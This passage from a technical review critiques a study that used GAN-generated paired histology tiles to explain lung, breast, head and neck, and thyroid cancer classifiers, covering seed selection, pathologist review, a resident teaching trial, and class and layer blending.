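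The reversed share would also make it possible to calculate how often the classifier's predictions match the labels of the synthetic tiles. Call this accuracy A, the concordant share C and the reversed share R. Both predictions are right in a concordant pair and both are wrong in a reversed pair. In every other pair the two images get the same prediction, so exactly one is right. Therefore

$$A = C + \frac{1-C-R}{2} = \frac{1+C-R}{2}$$

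If no breast pairs were reversed, A would be 68%. If 35.9% were reversed, as many as were concordant, A would be 50%, the same as guessing.

For lung, head and neck, and thyroid, more than half of all seeds are concordant, so the reversed pairs must be in the minority. For breast, the published shares alone don't guarantee this. A further assumption helps: that the two predictions for a seed are either independent or tend to agree, as the shared layout suggests. If they are independent, C is the product of the classifier's accuracies under the two labels, and a product of two numbers with average A can't be larger than A². If they tend to agree, C is smaller still. This gives

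$$\sqrt{C} \le A \le \frac{1+C}{2}$$

The accuracy must then be 88% to 89% for thyroid, 76% to 79% for lung and for head and neck, and 60% to 68% for breast. The missing figure therefore matters little for the other three models, but more for the breast model. There, up to 16% of the seeds could be reversed, so there may be anything from no reversed pairs to almost one for every two concordant pairs.

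Keeping only the concordant breast pairs can make a random difference look consistent. Suppose that switching the label makes the tissue darker in some pairs and lighter in others, at random, and that the classifier associates dark tissue with receptor-negative tumours. The concordant pairs will be those in which the tile labelled negative happened to come out darker, and an equal number of pairs showing the opposite difference will have been discarded. A pathologist who sees only the concordant pairs may conclude that receptor-negative tumours are darker, even though the generator learned nothing of the kind. The difference reflects the classifier's association, and isn't evidence that the tumours themselves are darker.

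Counting reversed pairs would be easy. The histox code already detects them and can print an exclamation mark next to each. Its results table groups them with the other non-concordant pairs, but it keeps both predictions for every seed, so a user can recover the count. A large share of reversed pairs would also expose the mistake of entering the classes in the wrong order. For a pair to be concordant, the prediction the code checks must be low under the first label and high under the second, so swapping the classes turns concordant pairs into reversed ones.

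### Whether other classifiers choose the same seeds

A different classifier with similar accuracy might select different pairs and so lead to a different explanation. Dolezal and colleagues tested this on the thyroid data. Their standard classifiers use Xception, a common design for image networks. They trained three more thyroid classifiers with other designs and ran them on images from the same generator.

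| Thyroid classifier | External AUROC | Strongly concordant seeds | Overlap with Xception's concordant seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.97 | 41.2% | |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.98 | 42.6% | 90.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.97 | 31.6% | 89.5% |
| ResNet18 | 0.96 | 27.0% | 90.0% |

Dolezal and colleagues also compared classifiers that treat stain colour differently. The standard thyroid classifier selected 92.1% of the seeds chosen by a classifier that used the full Reinhard method, 92.7% of those chosen by one that used the Macenko method, and 90.0% of those chosen by one trained without stain normalisation. They conclude that all these classifiers yield similar seeds.

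How impressive this overlap is depends on whether weakly concordant seeds count. With them included, the standard classifier found 77.4% of all seeds concordant, so a random list of seeds would overlap with its selection by about 77%. If only strongly concordant seeds count, a random list would overlap by about 41%, and an overlap of 90% would be remarkable.

The broader meaning seems more likely, because Dolezal and colleagues first define a seed as classifier-concordant when both predictions match the labels, and only then divide these seeds into weak and strong. The reported overlap of 89.5% also suggests this. MobileNetV2 had 316 strongly concordant seeds out of 1,000. An overlap of 282 seeds would be 89.2% and 283 would be 89.6%, so no whole number of seeds gives 89.5%. This isn't proof, since the comparison might have used another set of seeds or contain a rounding error.

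In the broader sense, the classifiers agree more than they would by chance, but only moderately. The standard classifier would reject about 23 of 100 seeds picked at random, but it rejected only 7 to 11 of every 100 picked by one of the other classifiers. Using another classifier's selection therefore cuts rejections by roughly half to two thirds.

Most of these comparisons give only the share of another classifier's seeds that the standard classifier also selected, not the share of the standard classifier's seeds that the other one missed. A stricter classifier can score well on this measure by choosing few seeds. If the figures did refer to strong pairs, for example, ResNet18 would share 243 of its 270 seeds with Xception, but those 243 would be only 59% of Xception's 412.

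The test was also easiest to pass with the thyroid model, because its high concordance rate makes a large overlap likely by chance. With the breast model, a random list would overlap by only about 36%, so a 90% overlap would have been much stronger evidence. Dolezal and colleagues caution that the classifier's design and training may affect which seeds it selects, and that the method needs a classifier that performs well.

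Even if the classifiers selected exactly the same pairs, they might use different features. Suppose that in one pair the *BRAF*-like image has more papillae and pinker cytoplasm. A classifier that relies on papillae and one that relies on colour will both select this pair. All the thyroid classifiers learned from the same slides, so they may also share faults. Their agreement shows that the list of pairs is fairly stable. A better check of whether the list depends on what a classifier has learned would include a network trained on shuffled labels, as in randomisation tests for saliency maps.

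### Pathologists and the classifier received different pictures

The pathologists who reviewed the pairs saw each generated tile at the full 512 × 512 pixels, without stain normalisation. The classifier received the cropped, shrunken and recoloured version. So the pathologists could see things in a pair that had no influence on whether the classifier selected it.

The crop affects the lung and breast models. Their synthetic tiles are 400 micrometres wide and the classifiers' tiles 302, so the classifiers received only the central 57% of the area. The other 43% is a border 49 micrometres wide, or about five cell nuclei. If the adenocarcinoma image has a well-formed gland in this border and the squamous image doesn't, a pathologist may well report gland formation as the difference, although the gland can't have affected the prediction. The border and the centre will often show the same kinds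 of change, since the label affects the whole tile, but the full image doesn't show whether this is true of a particular feature. The thyroid model doesn't have this problem because its tiles are 302 micrometres wide. Dolezal and colleagues don't give the width for the head and neck model.

The colour mismatch affects all four models. The pathologists saw the original colours, to spare them the odd ones that normalisation can produce, but a uniform tint that is obvious to a pathologist may be almost gone from the classifier's input. Normalisation can also create differences, because a tile of mostly pink stroma needs a different correction from a tile full of blue-purple nuclei. If switching the label adds stroma, the same nucleus may reach the classifier in a slightly different colour in each image.

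The overlap figures show that the choice of thyroid seeds doesn't depend much on how the software treats colour, since a thyroid classifier trained without normalisation chose mostly the same seeds. They don't make colour unimportant, because a colour difference that a pathologist notices in one of these pairs may still have had no effect on the standard classifier's prediction.

The pathologists also judged realism, variety and agreement with the labels only on strongly concordant images, which came from about a quarter of the breast seeds and two fifths of the thyroid seeds. Their approval therefore applies to those images and not to the generator's output as a whole. Because the classifier had already confirmed the label of every image they saw, the pathologists' finding that the images fitted their labels isn't independent evidence that the generator follows the label.

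Showing pathologists the classifier's exact input next to the full tile would easily fix the mismatch in crop and colour. The software can already produce this input, and Dolezal and colleagues displayed synthetic images both before and after stain normalisation at the workstation for the pathology trainees. The comparison function in histox displays pairs cropped to the area the classifier receives, but with their original colours.

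## What the images showed in four cancers, and what trainees learned from them

For each of the four tumour types, specialist pathologists first looked at 50 or more synthetic images from strongly concordant pairs without knowing which label the generator had received. They then saw the two images of each pair side by side with their labels, described the differences and judged whether the differences fitted what they knew about the two classes. Dolezal and colleagues report themes, such as more dead tissue in one class, and give no statistics on how far the pathologists agreed.

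### Lung cancer as a trial run

The team began with lung cancer because pathologists already know how its two main types differ. The training slides, 467 adenocarcinomas and 474 squamous cell carcinomas, came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour slides and molecular data. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.98 on external test slides from the public collection of the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC).

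The pathologists found the expected differences. The adenocarcinoma images had glands, papillae and micropapillae (small tufts of cells without a supporting core). The squamous images had keratin and intercellular bridges (fine threads between neighbouring cells).

Some strongly concordant pairs were more problematic because neither image contained any tumour. In some of these pairs, the squamous image had more necrosis. In others, the stroma differed in ways that wouldn't help a pathologist make a diagnosis. Some squamous images had an orange tint.

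These pairs may reveal more about the classifier than the textbook ones do. If it responded only to glands and keratin, it wouldn't give confident, opposite predictions for two images with neither, so it must also respond to something else. Necrosis is a reasonable candidate, since squamous tumours of the lung often have dead tissue at their centres. The tint is harder to interpret, because it could be a staining confounder that normalisation had largely removed from the classifier's input. The pairs alone can't show which difference mattered, and Dolezal and colleagues don't say how many of the 311 strongly concordant lung seeds were of this kind.

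### Three molecular labels

The breast models learned oestrogen receptor status from TCGA slides. The classifier's AUROC was 0.81 on the CPTAC test slides. It had averaged 0.87 in cross-validation, where the team repeatedly trained on two thirds of the TCGA slides and tested on the rest. Two breast pathologists concluded that the receptor-negative images had a higher grade, meaning the tissue looked less like normal breast. They also saw more lymphocytes within the tumour, necrosis, or apocrine differentiation, in which tumour cells come to resemble those of sweat glands. Pathologists already associate all of these features, including grade, with receptor-negative tumours. A network that recognised only grade could therefore predict receptor status fairly well, and its image pairs might look much like these.

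For head and neck cancer, the training slides came from a single institution and the test slides from TCGA. A training tumour counted as positive for human papillomavirus (HPV) if a PCR test detected the virus's genetic material or a stain detected p16, a protein that builds up in cells when the virus is active. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the 405 test slides, only 46 of which were HPV-positive.

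Two pathologists reviewed the head and neck images. The HPV-negative ones had more keratin, more cytoplasm, pleomorphic nuclei (nuclei of varying size and shape) and visible desmosomes, the junctions that fasten cells together. The HPV-positive ones had more inflammation, smaller and more uniform nuclei, and syncytial cells (cells packed so tightly that the borders between them disappear). These differences also match what pathologists knew. But the inflammation could also reflect where the tumours grow. HPV-positive cancers arise mostly in the tonsils and the base of the tongue, where lymphocytes are abundant anyway, so a network could use these cells as a clue to the tumour's location.

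The thyroid models were trained on TCGA slides, and the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.97 on tumours from the University of Chicago. All 76 *BRAF*-like tumours in this test set were papillary carcinomas and all 58 *RAS*-like ones were NIFTPs. The AUROC therefore shows that the classifier can separate the two diagnoses, but not that it can rank tumours with the same diagnosis by gene expression.

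A thyroid pathologist and a pathology fellow found differences of four kinds in the thyroid pairs:

- **Nuclei:** enlargement, irregular membranes and chromatin clearing, which makes the inside of the nucleus look pale.
- **Architecture:** papillae and elongated follicles.
- **Colloid:** a darker colour and scalloping, a row of small bites along the edge.
- **Stroma:** fibrosis (scarring), calcification (calcium deposits) and ossification (bone formation).

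In the published examples, the papillae, fibrosis and scalloping appear in the *BRAF*-like images. Saliency maps of the same classifier had conveyed little about papillae, colloid or stroma, so the image pairs gave the pathologists additional information.

Many of the published pairs differ in several ways at once. In one, the *BRAF*-like image has papillae, a papillary vessel and a cyst, while the *RAS*-like image has follicles, colloid and a different kind of vessel. The classifier's prediction changed sign, but any of these differences might have caused the change. In another pair, a cyst with a lining of cells becomes what looks like a tear, which is damage to the slice and not a feature of the tumour. A third pair is easier to interpret because the architecture stays much the same and the images differ mainly in the cells, which are flatter in the *RAS*-like image.

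### What the pathologists' review supports

The review is good evidence that the generators learned real differences between the classes. A generator that ignored its labels, or varied only the staining, would be unlikely to produce keratin in the squamous images and papillae in the *BRAF*-like ones. The review also shows that the classifiers' predictions tend to match the labels on images that contain such features.

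Finding features new to pathology is one of the main reasons to use the method, but the themes contain none. A thyroid pathologist reviewed all 412 strongly concordant thyroid pairs, and the "vast majority" showed features that experts already associated with the *BRAF–RAS* score. Unfortunately, Dolezal and colleagues don't describe the remaining pairs, where an unknown effect of the tumour's biology or a fault in the classifier would most likely have turned up.

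The side-by-side stage also favoured familiar findings. A pathologist who knows that an image is labelled "receptor-negative" will look for high grade and lymphocytes, and may overlook a difference that no textbook mentions. Asking for the differences before revealing the labels would have been more informative. So would then counting how many pairs showed each difference, because without a count a theme could describe 40 pairs out of 50 or only 5.

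In later work on pancreatic tumours, *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow for Generation of Clinical-Grade Synthetic Pathology Images*, Xu, Nasir and colleagues (2026) trained a conditional StyleGAN2 on seven tumour types. Two pathologists rated 140 synthetic tiles on a scale from 0 (doesn't look real) to 3 (represents the tumour type well). One had helped to develop the model. The other, who had not, also rated 70 real tiles mixed in at random. They gave the same score to only 52% of the synthetic tiles, though they agreed on 81% about whether the features of the tumour type were present at all. With this much disagreement, a summary by one or two reviewers may depend a good deal on who they are.

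A second problem with the ratings is that an expert can favour images that are more typical than real tissue. Xu and colleagues made half of the synthetic tiles using truncation, which moves the vector w halfway towards the average for its class and so makes the images more typical but less varied. The independent pathologist gave these tiles a mean score of 2.31, compared with 1.51 for the other synthetic tiles and 1.63 for the real ones, even though truncation worsened the FID from 6.6 to 29.1. Selecting strongly concordant pairs may also favour typical images, since a classifier is likely to be most confident about them.

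Other studies have tested whether pathologists can tell synthetic tissue from real tissue. In *Latent Diffusion Models with Image-Derived Annotations for Enhanced AI-Assisted Cancer Diagnosis*, pathologists trying to detect synthetic tiles had a median sensitivity and specificity of 0.55 each, barely better than guessing. *Histopathological domain adaptation with generative adversarial networks* cites a similar result for ovarian cancer, where pathologists chose correctly 54% of the time. Results were weaker in *Synthetic histopathological image generation for lung adenocarcinoma subtypes*, where experts considered only a limited subset of 1,124 synthetic images representative enough to show to the 33 participating pathologists and residents. Even perfectly realistic images can misrepresent the difference between two classes, because a generator can produce lifelike tissue under the wrong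 label.

### An hour of synthetic thyroid tumours

Dolezal and colleagues also used the thyroid pairs for teaching. Six pathology residents (doctors training to become pathologists) attended a standard lecture on thyroid tumours that covered how papillary carcinoma differs from NIFTP. They then classified 96 real images, spent an hour with synthetic ones, and classified another 96 real images from different patients.

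For the session, a specialist pathologist picked 46 varied pairs from the 412 that were strongly concordant. The residents saw these pairs in a slide presentation, which included videos for seven of them showing one image gradually turning into the other. They could also generate images themselves at a workstation.

Each test used images of 48 tumours, half papillary carcinomas and half NIFTPs. Each image consisted of three tiles from one tumour. Each tumour supplied two images, one of tiles with strong classifier predictions and one of tiles with weak predictions. According to the test's caption, the team used only tiles that the classifier had predicted correctly.

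| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.7% | 79.0% | 0.021 |
| Strong predictions | 74.3% | 83.0% | 0.012 |
| Weak predictions | 70.8% | 75.0% | 0.132 |

On average, a resident went from about 70 correct answers out of 96 to about 76. The p-value comes from a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement, so the published confidence interval has a lower limit of 1.7 percentage points and no upper limit. A rough two-sided interval calculated from the same figures runs from about 0.4 to 12 points, so the true gain could have been negligible or large.

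Even this interval doesn't account for the possibility that the second test was easier by chance, since the team split the tumours at random between the two tests. Suppose that the residents' average accuracy varied from tumour to tumour with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The difference in difficulty between two random sets of 48 tumours would then have a standard deviation of about 4 points, not much smaller than the reported gain of 6.3. The paired t-test doesn't correct for this, because an easier second test raises every resident's score together. Giving half of the residents the tests in reverse order would have balanced out any difference in difficulty.

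The bigger weakness is that the study had no control group. The residents spent an extra hour on a distinction they had just practised 96 times, and an hour with real tiles might have helped them as much. Dolezal and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and caution that it was not powered to separate the benefit of synthetic images from that of repeated exposure. This slightly understates the problem, because adding more residents could not separate the two without a comparison group.

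The participants also seem to have been co-authors. In a later version of their preprint, Dolezal and colleagues list six co-authors who assessed the quality of the synthetic images and "participated in the educational curriculum", presumably the six residents. If so, they had a stake in the result and may have seen synthetic tissue before the first test. Two of the pathologists who reviewed the synthetic images also created and taught the session.

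### Why the residents' progress isn't evidence about the classifier

Even a large, well-controlled gain would show only that the images had taught the residents to recognise the two kinds of tumour. If the thyroid classifier relied only on a tint that the generator drew along with papillae, the residents could still learn to recognise papillae in real tumours and do better on the second test.

Conversely, a faithful explanation of the classifier's behaviour might teach the residents nothing if the classifier relied on a faint texture that people can't see. If it relied on a staining artefact from the training slides, learning to spot that artefact wouldn't help them with slides from another hospital. A faithful explanation shows what the classifier responds to, so its images are good for teaching only if the classifier relies on true signs of the disease that people can see.

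The specialist's selection made the material even more suited to teaching. A teacher can reasonably leave out pairs that differ mainly in an odd colour or a tear, but someone checking the classifier would want to see those pairs in particular.

The residents gained 8.7 points on images with strong predictions and 4.2 points on images with weak ones. It isn't clear that these gains really differ. One has a p-value below 0.05 and the other doesn't, but that is not a test of the difference between them. If they do differ, the residents may have picked up the classifier's criteria, but a simpler explanation is that strong predictions tend to go to typical tiles, whose features are easier to learn.

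To test whether the residents had learned something about the classifier, the team could have asked them to predict its output. Tiles that the classifier gets wrong would be the most useful for this, because on those tiles a resident who has learned how the classifier behaves will answer differently from one who has only learned to recognise the tumour. Neither test included tiles that the classifier got wrong.

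### Later work on synthetic images in teaching

There still seem to be no controlled trials of teaching with synthetic tissue. Cecchini, Borowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Pathology Education*, review the opportunities and call for continued human oversight. Xu and colleagues developed their pancreatic images to train pathologists, especially in rare tumours. They did not test whether trainees learn from the images, and they say controlled studies should do so.

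The nearest available evidence comes from eye medicine. *Generative adversarial networks synthetic optical coherence tomography images as an education tool* describes a randomised trial with 20 medical students and 20 ophthalmology residents. They learned to recognise diseases of the macula, the central part of the retina, from optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Half trained for 30 minutes on GAN-generated scans and half on real ones.

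The group that trained on synthetic scans improved from a median score of 80 to 92 within minutes of the training, and its mean a week later was also about 92. The group that trained on real scans went from a mean of 66 to about 93. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in their scores or in how much they improved. This doesn't prove that synthetic scans are as good as real ones, since each group had only 20 learners and both finished with such high scores that the test could show little difference between them. Real scans produced at least as large a rise, and without that comparison the first group's progress could easily have been mistaken for a special benefit of synthetic images.

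## Class blending and layer blending

When the two images in a pair differ in many ways, a viewer can't tell which difference changed the classifier's prediction, or even which structure in one image became which in the other. Dolezal and colleagues used two techniques, both with a fixed seed, to split the change between the images into smaller parts. Class blending moves step by step from one class embedding to the other. Layer blending gives different class embeddings to different layers of the generator.

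### A straight line between two embeddings

If e_A and e_B are the learned embeddings of the two classes, class blending computes

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_A + \alpha\,e_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

and the generator draws a tile from the seed z and the blended embedding e(α). For the thyroid model, α = 0 gives the *BRAF*-like image of the pair, α = 1 gives the *RAS*-like image, and α = 0.5 gives a tile halfway between the two embeddings.

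Class blending moves in a straight line between two class embeddings, but the images it produces don't change linearly. The blended embedding passes through the mapping network and then changes the filters of many successive layers, and none of these steps is linear. As a result, intermediate tiles can look like tissue. For example, if a nucleus sits ten pixels further to the right in the second image, the tile halfway through the blend can contain one solid nucleus, five pixels along. A cross-fade, in which every pixel changes steadily from its first colour to its last, would show two half-transparent nuclei at that point.

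Equal steps in α don't produce equal changes in the image. If the generator's code rescales the blended embedding to a fixed length, as it does the original embeddings, the blended embedding's direction turns faster in the middle of the path than at the ends. With two embeddings at right angles, increasing α from 0 to 0.1 turns the direction by about 6 degrees, while increasing it from 0.45 to 0.55 turns the direction by about 11 degrees.

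The generator trained only with the two original embeddings. The discriminator never scored a tile made from a blend, so training did nothing to make such tiles realistic or give them a particular meaning. The *BRAF–RAS* score is continuous, but Dolezal and colleagues split it at 0 to get two labels for the cGAN. A tile made at α = 0.5 therefore doesn't represent a tumour with a score of 0.

### Smooth on average

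To test class blending, Dolezal and colleagues used 1,000 strongly concordant thyroid seeds. At the rate they reported, finding that many would have required screening about 2,400. They moved each seed from *BRAF*-like to *RAS*-like in 100 steps and recorded the classifier's prediction at each step. They then averaged the results across seeds, apparently after converting each prediction to the share of that seed's total change completed so far. The average changed smoothly over the 100 steps.

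That result could occur even if every seed changed abruptly. In the invented example below, five seeds each jump from −0.8 to +0.8 at a different point.

| Seed | α = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
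| 5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Average | −0.80 | −0.48 | −0.16 | +0.16 | +0.48 | +0.80 |

The average prediction across seeds rises in a straight line, although no single seed's prediction is ever between −0.8 and +0.8. A smooth average shows only that most seeds do not jump at the same point.

The confidence interval around the average doesn't help distinguish jumps from gradual change, because it shows how precisely the average is known. Even if all 1,000 seeds jumped, the interval would extend only about 3 percentage points either way. The standard deviation across seeds is more useful, because it would be 50 percentage points at the step where half of the seeds had jumped, but zero if all seeds changed at the same steady rate. Dolezal and colleagues plot the standard deviation but don't discuss it. A wide band would still be ambiguous, since seeds that change gradually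 but at different times also produce one.

The end points of the curve are uninformative because the seeds were selected for strong concordance, which requires one prediction below −0.5 and the other above +0.5. Every curve therefore starts low and ends high. Unselected seeds would show whether the prediction usually follows the embedding. For many non-concordant seeds, the curve would presumably stay on one side of zero.

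Curves for single seeds would show how abrupt the changes are. The histox code has a function that draws one, using 100 steps by default. A simple summary would be the largest change in any single step as a share of the seed's total change. With 100 steps, this would be about 1% for a perfectly even transition and 100% if all the change happened in one step.

A single curve can also help to explain a pair. Suppose the papillae in one tile disappear between α = 0.2 and 0.4, the colloid becomes paler between 0.6 and 0.8, and nearly all of the change in the prediction happens in the second range. The colloid is then a better candidate than the papillae for explaining the change. This is only a clue, since something less visible may have changed at the same time as the colloid, or the colloid may matter only once the papillae have gone. The pair alone doesn't provide this clue, and averaging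 over 1,000 seeds discards it.

Dolezal and colleagues recommend class blending mainly as a visual aid for pairs whose two images look very different. It works well for this because a viewer can follow a structure from one image to the other. Their preprint links to the interactive program the residents used, so anyone can try class blending.

### Intermediate images are not stages of disease

The generator learns from slides of different patients, each showing a tumour at one moment, and neither of its training losses involves time. A video in which one tumour gradually turns into another therefore isn't evidence of how the disease develops, although it is easily mistaken for that. In the thyroid example, the two ends of the video represent tumours that resemble those with different mutations, not early and late forms of the same tumour.

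In *High-resolution Controllable Prostatic Histology Synthesis using StyleGAN* (2021), Daroach, Yoder and colleagues observed the problem in prostate tissue. They trained StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 without class labels on tiles from 13 patients. A pathologist who tried to tell 80 synthetic tiles from 80 real ones was right only 45% of the time. The researchers then generated tiles from points along the straight line between the internal vectors w of two synthetic tiles. Each intermediate tile looked photorealistic, but the sequence didn't follow a realistic transition in the underlying pathology.

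Daroach and colleagues don't report how many paths they examined or how they judged them. They also moved between two unrelated tiles, whereas class blending keeps the seed fixed. Still, their observation shows that a generator can produce a convincing tile at every step even if no tumour ever passes through those states in that order.

### A generator trained on intermediate labels

Part of the difficulty comes from having only two labels. In *Modelling the Ki67 Index in Synthetic HE-Stained Images Using Conditional StyleGAN Model*, Piatriková, Tobiášová and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on a continuous label, the Ki67 index. This is the percentage of tumour cells that contain Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells. Laboratories measure it with a separate stain that turns positive cells brown. The researchers wanted to see how tissue with a high index looks under the ordinary haematoxylin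 and eosin stain.

They used 77 pairs of slides from seminoma, a tumour of the testis. Each pair came from adjacent slices of the same tissue, one with the ordinary stain and one stained for Ki67. The label for each ordinary tile was the share of brown pixels in the matching Ki67 tile. This gave 177,907 individually labelled tiles, whereas the four models of Dolezal and colleagues used weak labels. The labels are still approximate, because adjacent slices don't contain exactly the same cells.

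The generator, a conditional StyleGAN3, converts the index k into an embedding with a single fully connected layer, which amounts to

$$e(k) = b + k\,v$$

where b and v are vectors learned in training. Raising the index therefore moves the embedding along a straight line, just as class blending does. The difference is that the discriminator saw real tiles with intermediate labels, so training could penalise a synthetic tile that didn't resemble real tissue with an index of, say, 0.3.

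The middle of the range was poorly covered. Most real tiles had an index below 0.1, and only 2% were above 0.5. Piatriková and colleagues compared synthetic and real tiles in several ranges of the index. Synthetic tiles made for the range from 0.2 to 0.5 were closer to real tiles from 0.1 to 0.2 (FID 8.76) than to real tiles from their own range (FID 9.90). The order was the same (17.6 and 20.7) when the researchers calculated the distance with features from a network trained to predict Ki67 from tissue, instead of features learned from photographs. The generator therefore seems to have produced tiles with a lower index than it was given.

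The team then produced sequences of six images from one seed, raising the index from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. Two pathologists rated how realistic each of 40 sequences was, 20 from a generator trained on 5.3 million images and 20 from the same model after 10 million.

| Training images | Ratings of real | Partly real | Unreal | Pathologists within one category of each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
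| 5.3 million | 45% | 30% | 25% | 70% |
| 10 million | 42.5% | 15% | 42.5% | 55% |

Piatriková and colleagues conclude that longer training improved the images but made the changes along the sequence less realistic. They connect this with the perceptual path length, which rose during training while the FID fell. The perceptual path length is how much an image changes, measured by another network's features, when the generator's internal vector moves a tiny distance. Their explanation is reasonable, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. Unreal ratings rose from 10 out of 40 to 17 out of 40, while the number of real ratings hardly changed. One sequence received the highest possible rating from one pathologist and the lowest from the other.

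The pathologists disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what a rising index should look like. One required a steady increase in the number of tumour cells, while the other also accepted changes within the cells, such as denser chromatin. Both judged the sequences against their expectations, so their ratings test plausibility. They rated sequences with growing areas of dead tissue as unreal, since dead tissue has no intact nuclei for the Ki67 stain to mark. But dead tissue sometimes takes up brown stain nonspecifically, and the labels were based on brown pixels. If this happened in the training slides, such a sequence would accurately reflect the labels and reveal a fault in them.

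The study explains what the generator associates with the index, but it doesn't yet explain a classifier, which Piatriková and colleagues describe as future work. They also don't report what their Ki67 network predicted for the sequences. Plotting the predicted index against the requested one would show how well the generator follows its label. Training the thyroid cGAN on the *BRAF–RAS* score itself, as this study did with its index, could improve that model too, because it would learn from real tumours with intermediate scores, if there were enough of them.

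### Different labels for different layers

Class blending changes everything in the tile at once, from the shape of the follicles to the colour of the stain. Layer blending is meant to separate these changes by scale. Normally, the generator uses 16 copies of a vector w calculated from one seed and one label. Layer blending instead calculates a w for each label from the same seed, then uses the *BRAF*-like w in some layers and the *RAS*-like w in the rest.

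The scale at which a layer works depends on the width of its grid squares. In the 302-micrometre thyroid tiles, a square on the 32 × 32 grid covers about 9 micrometres, roughly the width of a nucleus. Dolezal and colleagues don't say whether they number the layers from 0 or 1, so the table shows both numberings.

| Grid | Width of one square | Layers, counting from 1 | Layers, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
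| 4 × 4 | 76 μm | 1 | 0 |
| 8 × 8 | 38 μm | 2–3 | 1–2 |
| 16 × 16 | 19 μm | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| 32 × 32 | 9.4 μm | 6–7 | 5–6 |
| 64 × 64 | 4.7 μm | 8–9 | 7–8 |
| 128 × 128 | 2.4 μm | 10–11 | 9–10 |
| 256 × 256 | 1.2 μm | 12–13 | 11–12 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.6 μm | 14–16 | 13–15 |

Each filter covers 3 × 3 grid squares. On the 16 × 16 grid, that is 57 micrometres across, so a layer there can help determine where a follicle begins and ends. On the 256 × 256 grid, a filter covers less than 4 micrometres. Only a few layers follow, and their filters cover areas just as small, so changing the label there can't close a follicle 100 micrometres wide. It can change the texture of the fibres or the colour of the cytoplasm across the whole tile, because w rescales each filter in the same way everywhere.

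Early layers can also affect colour. In StyleGAN2, every grid adds to the final image's colours, so a coarse layer can tint a large area. Training tends to give the layers different roles but doesn't guarantee it, so each new generator needs checking.

Daroach and colleagues checked what the different layers control in prostate tissue by mixing two synthetic tiles. They generated one tile but used the other tile's w for some of the layers. The layers with grids up to 16 × 16 determined the glands and the position of their openings. The next layers, up to 128 × 128, determined the texture of the epithelium and stroma, and the finest layers determined the colour and the density of the nuclei. Their tiles were about 410 micrometres wide, so the same grid size corresponds to somewhat larger structures than in the thyroid model.

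The random noise inside the layers determined where structures appeared. Varying it in the coarse layers moved glands, and varying it in the fine layers moved cells, while features such as cell texture and epithelial thickness stayed much the same. Nuclei would therefore move during blending if the noise were not held constant.

### One thyroid tile under mixed labels

Dolezal and colleagues illustrate layer blending with six images, B1 to B6, from a single thyroid seed. They describe all of them except B5, another mixture, as follows.

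| Image | Layers with the *BRAF*-like embedding | Visible change from B1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | None | | *RAS*-like end of the comparison |
| B2 | 4–6 | Follicles smaller and less varied in shape | No move towards *BRAF*-like |
| B3 | 7–9 | Slightly clearer chromatin, pinker colour | Closer to *BRAF*-like |
| B4 | 10–12 | Ropier collagen, pinker colour | Not discussed |
| B6 | All | Fully *BRAF*-like image | *BRAF*-like end of the comparison |

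The features that each group of layers changed match the size of its grid squares. Layers 4 to 6 changed the follicles. They work on the 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 grids whichever way the layers are numbered, with squares of 9 to 19 micrometres. Layers 7 to 9 changed the chromatin and work mainly on squares of about 5 micrometres, half the width of a nucleus. Layers 10 to 12 changed the texture of the collagen and work on squares of 1 to 2 micrometres.

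B2 is the more informative result. In this tile, making the follicles smaller and more regular was not enough to move the prediction towards *BRAF*-like. This is evidence against attributing the change in prediction across the full pair to the smaller follicles, as a pathologist comparing the two images might.

The classifier may still use architecture. The pathologists listed papillae and elongated follicles as the architectural signs of *BRAF*-like tumours, and B2 is described as having neither. The coarsest layers, 1 to 3, kept the *RAS*-like embedding in B2, so B2 lacked any difference that those layers control. Smaller follicles might also matter in a tile that has *BRAF*-like nuclei.

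B3 shows that something controlled by layers 7 to 9 affects the prediction, but the chromatin became clearer and the colour pinker at the same time, and either change could be the cause. A pathologist would naturally choose the chromatin, because clearer chromatin is a recognised sign of papillary carcinoma. Stain normalisation makes a uniform tint a somewhat less likely cause, but if the cytoplasm became pinker while the nuclei stayed the same, normalisation would remove only part of the contrast between them. The layers may also have changed something too subtle for the viewers to notice.

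B4 is also pinker but isn't described as having clearer chromatin, so it can serve as a partial check. If its prediction stayed close to that of B1, a pinker colour would be a less likely explanation for B3. Dolezal and colleagues don't make this comparison, and it wouldn't be decisive because B3 and B4 may be pinker in different places.

Dolezal and colleagues conclude from this example that layer blending reveals distinct structures at the architectural, cellular and stromal levels. One seed shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. The levels are also less distinct than the conclusion suggests. Layers 10 to 12 changed the texture of the stroma, but the amount of stroma, as in fibrosis, is a much larger feature and presumably depends on earlier layers. Colour changed in both B3 and B4.

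### Testing every combination of layers

Changing one group of layers at a time can miss a feature that matters only in combination with another. A full factorial test, which tries every combination of layer groups, would find such cases. The 2023 paper does not include one, but running it would require adding little more than a loop to the existing software.

The 16 layers could form five groups: 1–3, 4–6, 7–9, 10–12 and 13–16. Giving each group either the *RAS*-like or the *BRAF*-like embedding would produce 2⁵ = 32 images per seed. The published example shows five of these combinations, which are its two end images and B2, B3 and B4.

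Write g_j = 1 if group j has the *BRAF*-like embedding and g_j = 0 if it has the *RAS*-like one, and let f be the classifier's prediction. The main effect of group j is the average change in the prediction when that group switches, taken over all 16 settings of the other four groups:

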